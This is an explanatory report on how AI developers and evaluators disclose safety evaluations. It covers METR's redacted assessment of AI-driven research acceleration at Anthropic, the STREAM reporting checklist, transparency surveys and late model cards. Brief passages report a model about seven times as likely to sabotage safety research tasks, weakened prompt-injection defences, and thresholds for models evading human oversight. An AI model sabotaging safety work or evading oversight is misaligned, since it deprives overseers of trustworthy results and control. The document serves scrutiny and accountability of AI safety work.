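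Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outsiders, on how much they disclosed about the conditions of the evaluations, from 0 (nothing) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.15 for describing their procedures, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for selection and payment. Seventeen of the 20 disclosed nothing on selection and payment, including all three of METR's reports in the sample. The scores measure only disclosure, not the quality of the evaluations.

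METR's November assessment discloses much more about its conditions, but an evaluator can disclose all of its conditions and still be unable to publish its evidence. METR published its approach to this problem in October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, while METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether important findings depended on the redacted information.

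METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk under these terms. Readers can learn what METR thinks from its conclusions, but they would also need the evidence to look for mistakes, compare it with other sources and perhaps decide that METR was wrong. METR acknowledges that the public cannot scrutinize its assessment of Anthropic in this way.

### What counts as a doubling

The version of Anthropic's safety policy that took effect in July 2026 includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the threshold has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect its overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. It must also be plausible that AI automating the research is the cause, rather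 than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Unlike most thresholds in safety policies, this one is numerical. It is a doubling of the pace of research relative to an earlier period, so the result depends on which period the company chooses. If it picks a slow period, it will reach a doubling sooner. If AI was already helping with research in that period, the ratio will understate how much AI has changed the pace.

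"Overall capabilities" are also much harder to measure than performance on tests with answer keys. Because the policy covers expected as well as observed progress, Anthropic could in principle cross the threshold based on a forecast, before any measurement reached 2.

### Three months of estimates

Anthropic published its second risk report, a 186-page document covering February to July, on 14 August 2026. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company wrote that Claude now produced a "large majority" of the code merged into its production software, and that AI was significantly speeding up its research. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report, found the company noticeably less confident in that rating than before, because the models had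 saturated its best task-based tests.

In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a less definite private version. Markus Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

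METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2". The criticism is fair because nobody can measure the pace of research to within 0.03, so an estimate of 1.97 is no reason to think that the true figure is below the threshold of 2. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best guess but left out the company's doubt about it. According to KSL, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

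The August report did reveal other awkward facts about Anthropic, such as an eleven-month gap in one of its misuse filters that the company had failed to notice. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz was grateful for so much voluntary disclosure and counted it in the company's favour, but he was assuming that Anthropic wasn't silently leaving out the worst, and he had no way to test that in August.

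The next two estimates appeared in system cards. Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the September card for Opus 5.5, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The figure in the Haiku 5.5 card was about 1.7. In the first week of November, Anthropic warned in its S-1 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and METR's assessment came out the same week.

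| Date in 2026 | Document | Estimate or claim |
|---|---|---|
| August | Risk report, public version | Faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Risk report, private version | Just below 2, possibly above it |
| September | Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 |
| Autumn | Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 |
| Early November | S-1 | "May imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | Around 2 |

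In the public documents, the estimate rose from 1.5 to about 2 in six weeks. The private version suggests that much of this rise came from changes in what Anthropic disclosed and which models it counted, because the company's central estimate had been almost 2 since August. However, the figures may not all measure the same thing, and outsiders can't easily tell which of them do.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

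METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time people, or roughly 27 person-weeks. METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff. Anthropic also supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what it saw. The list includes:

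- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks
- the computing power used in different kinds of training
- past improvements in the efficiency of algorithms and hardware use
- headcount, and which staff had contributed to which advances
- lines of code, spending on AI agents and internal surveys
- documents about research that models had done by themselves.

Anthropic turned down a small number of requests for information it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics. It also had two employees work closely with METR to collect data, do some of the analysis and comment on the results. METR believes these two know more than anyone else at Anthropic about measuring the acceleration, so their help probably improved the assessment. But METR also relied on employees of the company it was assessing for some of its data and analysis.

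The scores for unreleased models made the most difference to what METR could conclude. Three of these models appear in the report as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 and finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at the public models could still argue that the pace has stayed the same apart from one jump, at Mythos. The internal models' scores rule this out, which no independent rerun of public benchmarks could have done.

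Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR likewise said its main figure differed from the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card because METR had included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released.

### How the index works

METR measured the pace with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI designed the original index to put models on a single scale even when they have taken different tests. It treats the score of a model on a benchmark as

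score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and a describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit a large table of results. A model's C is then its score on the index.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a benchmark has D = 140 and a = 0.1. A model at 140 on the index would score 50%, a model at 150 would score 73%, and one at 160 would score 88%. The second ten-point increase adds less to the score because there are fewer questions left that the model gets wrong. Harder benchmarks then provide most of the information, so the index can track progress over years in which many individual tests have saturated.

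To measure acceleration, METR compared the slope of Anthropic's scores over time before and after October 2025. The later slope was 1.9 times the earlier one. At that rate, scores would rise about as much in one year as they previously did in two.

METR reported several other figures that help readers judge the 1.9.

| Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 1.9 | Main estimate from the index |
| 1.5 to 2.8 | 95% confidence interval for the main estimate |
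| 1.1 to 2.9 | Main estimates under other reasonable choices of analysis |
| 1.4 | Estimate when models from all developers are included |
| Around 2, perhaps 1.3 or 3 | What most of the METR staff on the project believe after seeing all the evidence |

The confidence interval reflects the scatter of the scores around the trend, but not the uncertainty about whether METR analysed them in the best way. Other ways of analysing them give results ranging from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to a near tripling of the rate of progress.

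Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. The first is that the index understated Anthropic's earlier figures, which would make some of the apparent speed-up an artefact. In the invented example, if the company's earlier pace had been 13.6 points a year instead of 10, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to 1.4. The second is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case its models' scores would be a poor guide to its progress. METR wasn't able to publish enough data for readers to choose between the two.

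The index relies on tasks whose answers are easy to verify. A model that has become twice as good at such tasks may have improved much less at choosing a research question or recognising that a result is wrong for an interesting reason. Experts still found Mythos 5.2 weak in both of these abilities, among others. METR therefore limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks", while the threshold in Anthropic's policy covers overall capabilities. METR also notes that the index has sometimes understated how quickly the models' practical effects grew, so it could either overstate or understate overall progress.

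Whether progress was "twice as fast" also depends on the index's scale. A ten-point gain near the top may be harder to achieve, or matter more in practice, than one near the bottom. Spacing the models differently, while keeping the same ranking, could show a steady pace or an even sharper acceleration. METR is also cautious about the baseline because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

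### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. That removes the most obvious explanation other than AI, but leaves others, such as better ideas from people or a larger staff. METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

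Progress has sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. These models first appeared during METR's baseline period of March 2024 to October 2025, so their arrival alone doesn't explain why Anthropic has sped up since then.

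The factor-of-2 threshold compares the current pace of progress with the past pace, while Anthropic's August claim, as Benzinga describes it, compares the current pace with research without AI. Suppose that progress is now exactly twice as fast as before and that AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI makes the current pace only about 1.7 times what it would otherwise be (2/1.2). A company could therefore truthfully deny that AI has doubled its pace while being at or above the threshold, provided that AI is a plausible main cause of the increase.

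Anthropic's staff gave far higher estimates. In informal polls on the company's Slack, people who used its most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae, METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because one person's productivity isn't the same as the company's rate of progress.

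A simple calculation illustrates the second reason. Suppose that half the time on a research project goes to work that AI can speed up 12 times, and the other half to waiting for experiments to run. The project now takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 54%, of its former time, so research goes only 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI made the first half instantaneous, research would go only twice as fast. An employee who thinks only of the hours spent at the keyboard could still honestly report a 12-fold speed-up.

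People can also misjudge how long their own work takes. In a trial METR published in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when they had taken 19% longer. The tools have improved a lot since, but people haven't necessarily become better at estimating their effect.

Counting code avoids relying on people's impressions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, put this figure into several standard economic models and found that in all of them, coding agents more than doubled a researcher's total output. He had to assume that each line is as good and as concise as before, which is doubtful when a model writes the code. Others at METR disagree with his estimate. Like the polls, it concerns what a researcher produces,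 which can grow much faster than the models improve.

In September, Anthropic introduced a further measure, the R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company used Slack messages and other internal records to estimate how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning that the model does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The index measures who does the work, not how quickly the models get better, although some readers combine it with METR's 1.9. METR learned in its interviews that the speed-up still came mainly from AI assisting people, with some signs that models would soon contribute more by themselves.

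### The redactions and Anthropic's defence of them

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic said it made cuts to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Some of the redactions are hard even to describe without revealing that information. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are.

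Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions on the day the report came out. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision and said it was still weighing the pros and cons.

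This is a serious argument, and for a safety report it is stronger than the usual one about competition. If a particular way of using AI agents has doubled the speed of research, publishing it could lead every other developer to do the same. But the argument justifies withholding the causes of the acceleration much better than it justifies withholding its size. According to KSL, the redactions also limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates of the acceleration. A rival couldn't work out the method from a ratio. Anthropic might reply that a detailed trend would reveal how strong its next model is. That is plausible, but it is a commercial reason, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in the same month.

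Readers lose more from the missing pages because the evidence was ambiguous even to the people who saw it. METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them. Another competent team might have read the same documents and arrived at 1.4. METR wrote that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal for questions this important.

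The missing evidence matters most for the forecast. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But it said it was not confident in this assessment, and that its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detail. Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Outsiders can follow her arithmetic, but they can't check its most important assumption, that the acceleration will compound, because that depends largely on those bottlenecks.

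A second reviewer would help more than a longer public report. A government institute could read the full 100-page report in confidence and publish whether it agreed with METR's estimate and its account of the bottlenecks. Mowshowitz would go further and have Congress subpoena the report, as the journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested, so that Anthropic no longer chooses who reads it.

Anthropic has also committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment in an essay on 12 September that called for slower progress in AI. METR had already begun its assessment by then. McCandlish described the assessment as separate from this plan but a good illustration of why such evaluators are useful.

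An embedded evaluator could update an estimate whenever a new model finished training, whereas METR's access for this project ended on 29 October. Before the company published a risk report, the evaluator could also notice if the public version expressed more confidence than the private one. Being inside the company doesn't give an evaluator the right to publish, but the two sides could agree at the start on a short list of figures to release whatever the results, such as the rate of progress, the baseline and the range under other methods. Anthropic would then have to decide what was too sensitive before it knew which results were inconvenient.

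### Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold

METR published a second document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on 5 November. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it "plausible" that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold by then. The two findings are compatible because an early warning is meant to come before the danger.

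Cotra went further and concluded that the company appears to have crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. She works at METR but had no part in the project and did not see the unredacted report, so she had the same evidence as any other reader. Her conclusion is reasonable if the index is a good enough proxy for overall capabilities and if March 2024 to October 2025 is the right baseline. A reader who doubts either could just as reasonably consider the question open.

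It is unclear from the published numbers whether the true ratio is above 2. If we treat METR's confidence interval as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that it is above 2 is about 37% with the curve centred on 1.9, or 56% with it centred on the middle of the interval. Those odds are close to even, and they don't account for other ways to analyse the data, most of the objections to the index or the evidence that Anthropic redacted. The 1.9 is also an average over the year since October 2025, so the current rate is higher if progress has continued to speed up. METR saw signs of such a speed-up in some of the growth rates.

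Anthropic's own statements place the company close to the threshold but are inconsistent about which side it is on. Its wording in August, "not yet by a factor of 2", and in November, "may imminently meet", puts it just below. In the Mythos 5.2 card of 9 November, Anthropic listed the model's limitations in AI research. These are evidence that the model can't replace a researcher, but they reveal little about whether it has helped to double the pace of research. The statement Anthropic added to its S-1 the next day needs careful reading because the threshold also covers expected progress.

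An outsider can be fairly confident that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks sped up after October 2025, and that AI was an important cause by the following autumn. METR had good access and took no fee, and McCandlish wrote that many of its conclusions matched his own. The exact factor is much less certain. Here too, a probability in the policy would help. If Anthropic had committed to act at a 25% chance of having reached the threshold, METR's published interval would have been enough, and the difference between 1.9 and 2 would hardly have mattered.

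McCandlish promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace and of where the company stood against its policy. The most useful thing the analysis could include is Anthropic's baseline rate, which would at least let readers recalculate the ratio themselves as new models appear.

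## How complete the published reports are

A report is complete if readers can work out what each important result means and have enough information to challenge it. One missing number, such as Anthropic's baseline rate of progress, can matter more to them than many pages of description. A developer can write ten pages about a test of dangerous knowledge without giving the number of questions or how well people do on them, though both could fit in one paragraph.

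The reports are long. For their comparison of 22 model cards and system cards, Campsie and colleagues collected about 476,000 words, which would take about 32 hours to read at 250 words a minute. They put the average system card at 30,700 words, but that figure probably leaves out the shorter documents, since 22 documents of that length would total about 675,000 words.

Anthropic's cards are the longest on average. OpenAI's longest card, for GPT-6 Astra, has about 28,000 words, according to Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online version of the collection that has since grown to 28 cards. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has 319 pages, according to the review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Its card for the 5.1 models has more than 200 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*.

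### What outsiders could check in a 319-page card

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, summarises a comparison of the 319-page card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The researchers found that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results because Anthropic used internal test software, its own evaluation methods, large computing budgets or settings that customers can't get. They found similar practices at OpenAI and Google, but thought Anthropic disclosed more than either about contamination and about how its models compare with competitors'.

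Independent tests could fill only part of this gap. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* explains that outsiders couldn't evaluate Mythos 5 because it was not open to the public. Fable 5 was public, but its safeguards complicated testing. In Anthropic's coding tool, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered any request the safeguards flagged, and the switch appeared only in a log. Most evaluators used Anthropic's API, which refused flagged requests. They had to choose between measuring Fable 5 alone and measuring the product with its refusals and substitutions. When Simula published its analysis, nobody outside Anthropic could test either model, because the company had shut both down worldwide to comply with a US export-control order.

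Simula's harshest criticism is that Anthropic's card reported declines in safety "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older models to compromise safety research tasks. The model and its safeguards had also become worse at blocking prompt injections, and the model handled self-harm risks less well. Simula found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's card was complete on this point because it included the results, but someone with an hour to spend on its 319 pages could easily have missed them.

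The researchers also criticised Anthropic for no longer disclosing some details about contaminated training data and for adding a safeguard that lowers the model's performance on advanced tasks without telling users. A customer affected by that safeguard could get worse results than the published ones and not know why.

Simula judged the documents without testing the models. Careful readers will also disagree about whether a headline is too reassuring. A checklist doesn't cover such problems of tone, but several people can apply it to the same report and get similar answers.

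### How STREAM grades a report

STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues' standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, is one such checklist, with 28 criteria in six categories.

| Category | Criteria | Example of what a report must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | A sample question and answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | How the developer or designers made the answer key |
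| Model elicitation | 3 | Which version of the model took the test |
| Model performance | 3 | The uncertainty of the score |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How well people did, or why there is no human comparison |
| Interpretation of results | 5 | What evidence would have changed the conclusion |

Not all 28 criteria apply to every test. Some concern only tests that people grade, for example, and others only tests that software grades.

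A report gets one point, half a point or nothing for each criterion. It gets half a point if it includes everything on a minimum list, and a full point if it also includes all or most of a second list. For uncertainty, a report could get half a point by giving a mean score of 47.3% with a 95% confidence interval of 42.1% to 52.5%. To get a full point, it would also have to give the number of times the developer ran the test.

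One criterion covers the question Mowshowitz asked about Mythos 5.2. A developer earns half a point for describing the results that would have changed its conclusion, and a full point if it also discloses whether it registered them in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. In the sample answer by McCaslin and colleagues, an imaginary company lists five conditions and would move the model to a higher risk level if the results met three of them. One condition is that the model raises novices' success by at least 30 percentage points.

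The same category includes how long the safety team had to consider the results before release and whether its members disagreed. Readers can't infer either from the scores. They might reasonably trust a verdict less if the team reached it in two days over several members' objections.

Only information in the report itself counts. If a benchmark's paper gives human scores but the developer's report omits them, the report gets no credit for them. The exception is that hazardous details left out of the report still count if it includes a third party's statement about them.

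McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion, so failing to describe how the developer recruited its graders is enough to fall short. STREAM measures only the reporting, so a bad test can get full marks if the report gives readers enough information to see that the test is bad.

### Three reports from spring 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. One of the tests in the o3 report was a set of multiple-choice questions about problems in virology experiments. Applying the rubric to what they found about that test gives these grades on six of the criteria:

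| Required information | In OpenAI's report | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Sample question and answer | None | 0 |
| Answer format and important details of scoring | One correct answer per question | At least ½ |
| Elicitation methods | Too little detail | 0 |
| Uncertainty of the score | No labelled confidence interval | 0 |
| Human scores | Included | At least ½ |
| Results that would have changed the conclusion | None specified | 0 |

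Whether o3 outscored the older o1 depended on the answer format. Both scored 59% when they had to pick one correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model has to identify every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report could therefore have wrongly concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

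OpenAI could not have mentioned SecureBio's recommendation in the o3 report, which came out first, but it could have warned that an easy format might hide a difference between models. Elsewhere in the report, it clearly explained that it had converted another test from multiple choice to open-ended questions.

For most tests, two of the three researchers graded the reporting independently. All three then discussed the grades, settled a few disagreements by majority vote and sent the results to the companies for comment. They did not grade red-teaming or uplift trials, which STREAM doesn't yet cover.

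| Report | Criteria at least partly satisfied for a test | A strength of the report |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (16 April 2025) | 11 of 20 for one test, 8 of 22 for another | Explained how OpenAI had changed a benchmark |
| Claude Opus 4 (22 May 2025) | At most 11 of 23 | Gave a threshold for each benchmark |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (27 June 2025) | At most 5 of 19 | Labelled its confidence intervals |

A report that combined the best practice of all three would have satisfied 16 of 23 criteria at least partly, and eight of those fully, so the companies could improve a good deal by copying one another. Some of the missing information was already public. Google had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models, although human scores were available for the tests it used. When Reed and colleagues added those scores, the model scored higher than experts on three of the six tests and close to them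 on the others. The human score for the virology test came from the harder version of the test, so that comparison somewhat favors the model.

None of the three reports met any of the other seven criteria, even partly. The companies published no sample questions, said too little about elicitation, and didn't specify which results would have changed their conclusions. Anthropic's report, for example, included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Readers couldn't tell whether the questions required facts or plans, so they had little idea what a high score meant.

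Publishing a single sample question would have answered this. Reed and colleagues suspect that developers worry about revealing hazardous information or contaminating the test. However, OpenAI had published a partly redacted question of this kind in 2024, and making one question out of 33 public would do little to contaminate the rest. The missing elicitation details are harder to publish because they can help attackers and may be commercially valuable. Reed and colleagues therefore recommend having a third party check them.

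The study is limited because the three reports came out before STREAM, so the companies had no chance to follow it, and because all the graders had helped write STREAM. The graders also chose some of the most detailed reports of the time, so the rest of the industry probably did worse. Their impression was that reporting had become more detailed over time, and OpenAI's thresholds and expert scores for GPT-6 Astra support this.

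### What broader surveys count

Surveys of many developers have to use cruder measures. The Stanford-led Foundation Model Transparency Index covers the whole process of making and selling a model, including its training data, computing power and effects on society. In the December 2025 edition, companies averaged 40 points out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney shared last place with 14. The researchers had changed the indicators and the set of companies since 2024, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that individual companies became more secretive.

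Another survey from the same month, *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025), used three language models to search for public documents on 50 AI models and vote on whether each topic was covered in detail, mentioned or absent. The whole survey cost less than $3. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, and most developers scored below 60%.

xAI could do well in one survey and badly in the other because they weight topics differently. In the Atlas, critical risks and safety evaluations together account for 45% of the score, and xAI's documents concentrate on such matters as refusals and resistance to attack. Even so, safety topics had the largest gaps overall. Deceptive behaviour was worth four points per model, or 200 for all 50, and the models lost 148 of them. They lost 124 of 200 on hallucinations and 116 of 200 on child safety.

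Neither survey shows whether a reader could challenge a particular result. A detailed account of a badly designed test can get full marks in the Atlas, and a company could score well in the Stanford index by disclosing its energy use and data sources, even if it left out its hacking tests.

The AI Agent Index covers 30 AI agents, which are products that can act for a user, such as AI-controlled web browsers. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that the researchers looked for 45 items of information on each agent, using material public by the end of 2025 and correspondence with the developers. They found nothing for 198 of the 1,350 items.

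Only 15% of the information about the agents was missing, but much of that was about safety. Browser agents were missing 64% of the safety items, business agents 63%, and chat agents 43%. For 25 agents, the developers disclosed no internal safety results, and for 23 they provided no data from outside testing. Developers disclosed a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of the 13 most autonomous agents.

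Some of the missing information may be in the system card of the underlying model, which often comes from a different developer. Staufer argues that such a card isn't enough, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and planning. The effect of different harnesses on benchmark scores supports this argument. The index records only whether information exists, so an agent with every safety item filled in could still have done badly on all its tests, or the tests could be poor.

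### Late, thin and missing reports

In 2025, three leading developers released important models without a safety report. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March and published a short model card about three weeks later. It told TechCrunch that it considered the release experimental and would publish documentation when the model became generally available. The report that Reed and colleagues graded came out on 27 June, three months after the model's release. Calling a release experimental warns users to expect faults, but the model can be just as useful to someone who wants to misuse it.

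OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model would not get one because it wasn't a frontier model. That reason has some merit, because a weaker model adds little danger if the company has already assessed a stronger one. But outsiders still need some evidence that the new model is weaker at dangerous tasks. OpenAI could have provided that evidence in a few pages, as it did in 2026 with its addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra.

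xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, and its model card is dated 20 August, six weeks later. According to the Future of Life Institute, the card covers tests of biology, chemistry, hacking and deception, all within three pages, and doesn't place the model at any level of a safety framework. Campsie and colleagues consider the card for Grok 4.6, released in August 2026, the first extensive one for any Grok model.

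Since January 2026, California has required a report by the day of release for the models its law covers. A report can meet that deadline and still contain little detail. The 14-page model card for Gemini 4 Argon would be an example if Google had published nothing else. Mowshowitz notes that the limitations it lists are general, such as hallucinations, plus occasional slowdowns and timeouts. The card summarises Google's assessment of dangerous abilities, but the details are in a separate 217-page safety report. In that report, Google says it couldn't rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching thresholds for cyberattacks, biological information and evading human oversight.

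Google said it wrote so much more than before because frontier models were advancing quickly and managing the risks responsibly required "greater transparency and accountability to the public". The report has new assessments of how far AI has automated research inside Google DeepMind, the risk of losing control of the models, and how the models tend to behave. Google kept its description of the safeguards vague to protect trade secrets. A grader using STREAM considers only one document, so the results would probably be very different for the short card and the long report.

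### Reports on open-weight models

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer can't withdraw it after discovering a danger or stop people from removing its safeguards. STREAM therefore requires developers of such models to predict how performance might improve over the next 12 to 24 months, compared with three to six months for other models.

The Future of Life Institute recorded what eight developers had disclosed by late 2025 about tests for four kinds of danger. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Meta were leading developers of open-weight models, although Alibaba's model in this comparison was closed.

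| Developer and model | Biology and chemistry | Hacking | Automating AI research | Deception and similar behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.5), OpenAI (GPT-5), Google DeepMind (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI (Grok 4) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta (Llama 4) | Mentioned, without methods | Yes, briefly | No | No |
| DeepSeek (R1), Z.ai (GLM-4.6), Alibaba (Qwen3-Max) | No | No | No | No |

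Z.ai disclosed that it had run its final safety tests on the version it released, but not what it had tested for. A "yes" in the table doesn't mean the reporting was good, and the institute's description of the reporting can be wrong. The institute lists human scores among the published details of Gemini 2.5 Pro's biology tests, while Reed and colleagues found none. The two may have read different versions of Google's model card, but the disagreement shows that a count of disclosures depends on who reads the reports.

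Developers of open-weight models often publish more than other developers about how they built their models, as DeepSeek did for V3. Mamirov and colleagues examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face and found that more than 90% covered architecture, computing requirements and performance measures. About 65% had something on safety evaluation, but it was often superficial.

By autumn 2026, the Free Systems collection included Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and models from Mistral and Thinking Machines. Their inclusion means only that the developers had published enough to summarise, which might be mostly benchmark scores. Outsiders can download an open-weight model, run the missing tests, and even train it further to remove refusals. This makes an incomplete report easier to correct than one on a closed model, but the results come too late to stop the release.

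### Evaluation Cards

Reuel and colleagues proposed Evaluation Cards in June 2026 to collect the missing context for benchmark scores in one place. They based the proposal on a review of 52 papers and on interviews with people who run or use evaluations. They also built a working website that draws on existing databases of results and benchmark descriptions, so developers don't have to fill in another form.

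The website first identifies what each score refers to. For example, it records a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, as a path that lists the MATH family of tests, the collection that reported the score, the MATH-500 version, the advanced questions within it, and accuracy as the measure. This prevents scores for different parts of a benchmark from being mistaken for the same result.

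The website also alerts readers to four kinds of problem:

- missing settings that someone would need to rerun the test
- gaps in the documentation of the benchmark
- results that only the developer, or only an outsider, has reported
- large differences between scores from different setups or organisations.

ARC Prize's two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, would trigger the last of these, and a reader could see which settings differed. The site doesn't grade developers. One view lists the exact missing settings for researchers, and another explains the same gaps in plain language for officials and other readers.

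In the first results, at least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and measure. The limit on answer length was missing for 95.6%, and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, was missing for 93.9%. For tests of agents, the plan and limits for the evaluation were always missing. The typical benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation that Reuel and colleagues looked for.

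Across 180 cases where both a developer and an outsider had reported on the same model and benchmark, the outsiders had supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers none. Part of this gap may arise because the website takes many results from testing software and public leaderboards, so it could miss a setting that a developer gave only deep in a long system card. A developer could fix that by publishing its settings in a form that software can read, which would take little work because it had to choose them before running the test.

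Evaluation Cards would help most with ordinary benchmark tables. They would help less with judgments about recent models' biology capabilities, because they have no equivalent record for red-teamers' accounts, expert ratings or uplift trials.

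## The argument for publishing evaluations, premise by premise

Filling the gaps in these reports takes work, and the work is worthwhile only if publishing evaluations makes AI safer. For that to be true, four things have to hold:

- The reports give outsiders information they could not get in another way.
- Outsiders can interpret the information.
- Somebody acts on it, or developers behave better because they expect to publish.
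- The benefits exceed the costs.

OpenAI's small model card from November 2026 is a useful test case, although it covers an image classifier rather than a frontier model. The classifier scores images by how likely they are to show child sexual abuse. OpenAI released it to selected organisations on 16 November, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). Eight days later, in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) praised the company for publishing a card with it. The co-authors include Margaret Mitchell, who led the original proposal for model cards.

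### What outsiders learn

In most countries it is a crime to possess images of child sexual abuse, so outside researchers can't collect them to test the classifier. OpenAI could test it because the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which receives reports of such images in the United States, gave the company controlled access to material from past cases. Other companies sell similar tools without publishing their error rates. In *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) counted fewer than five commercial classifiers for previously unidentified images, and wrote that buyers typically can't even find out which of two basic methods a tool uses.

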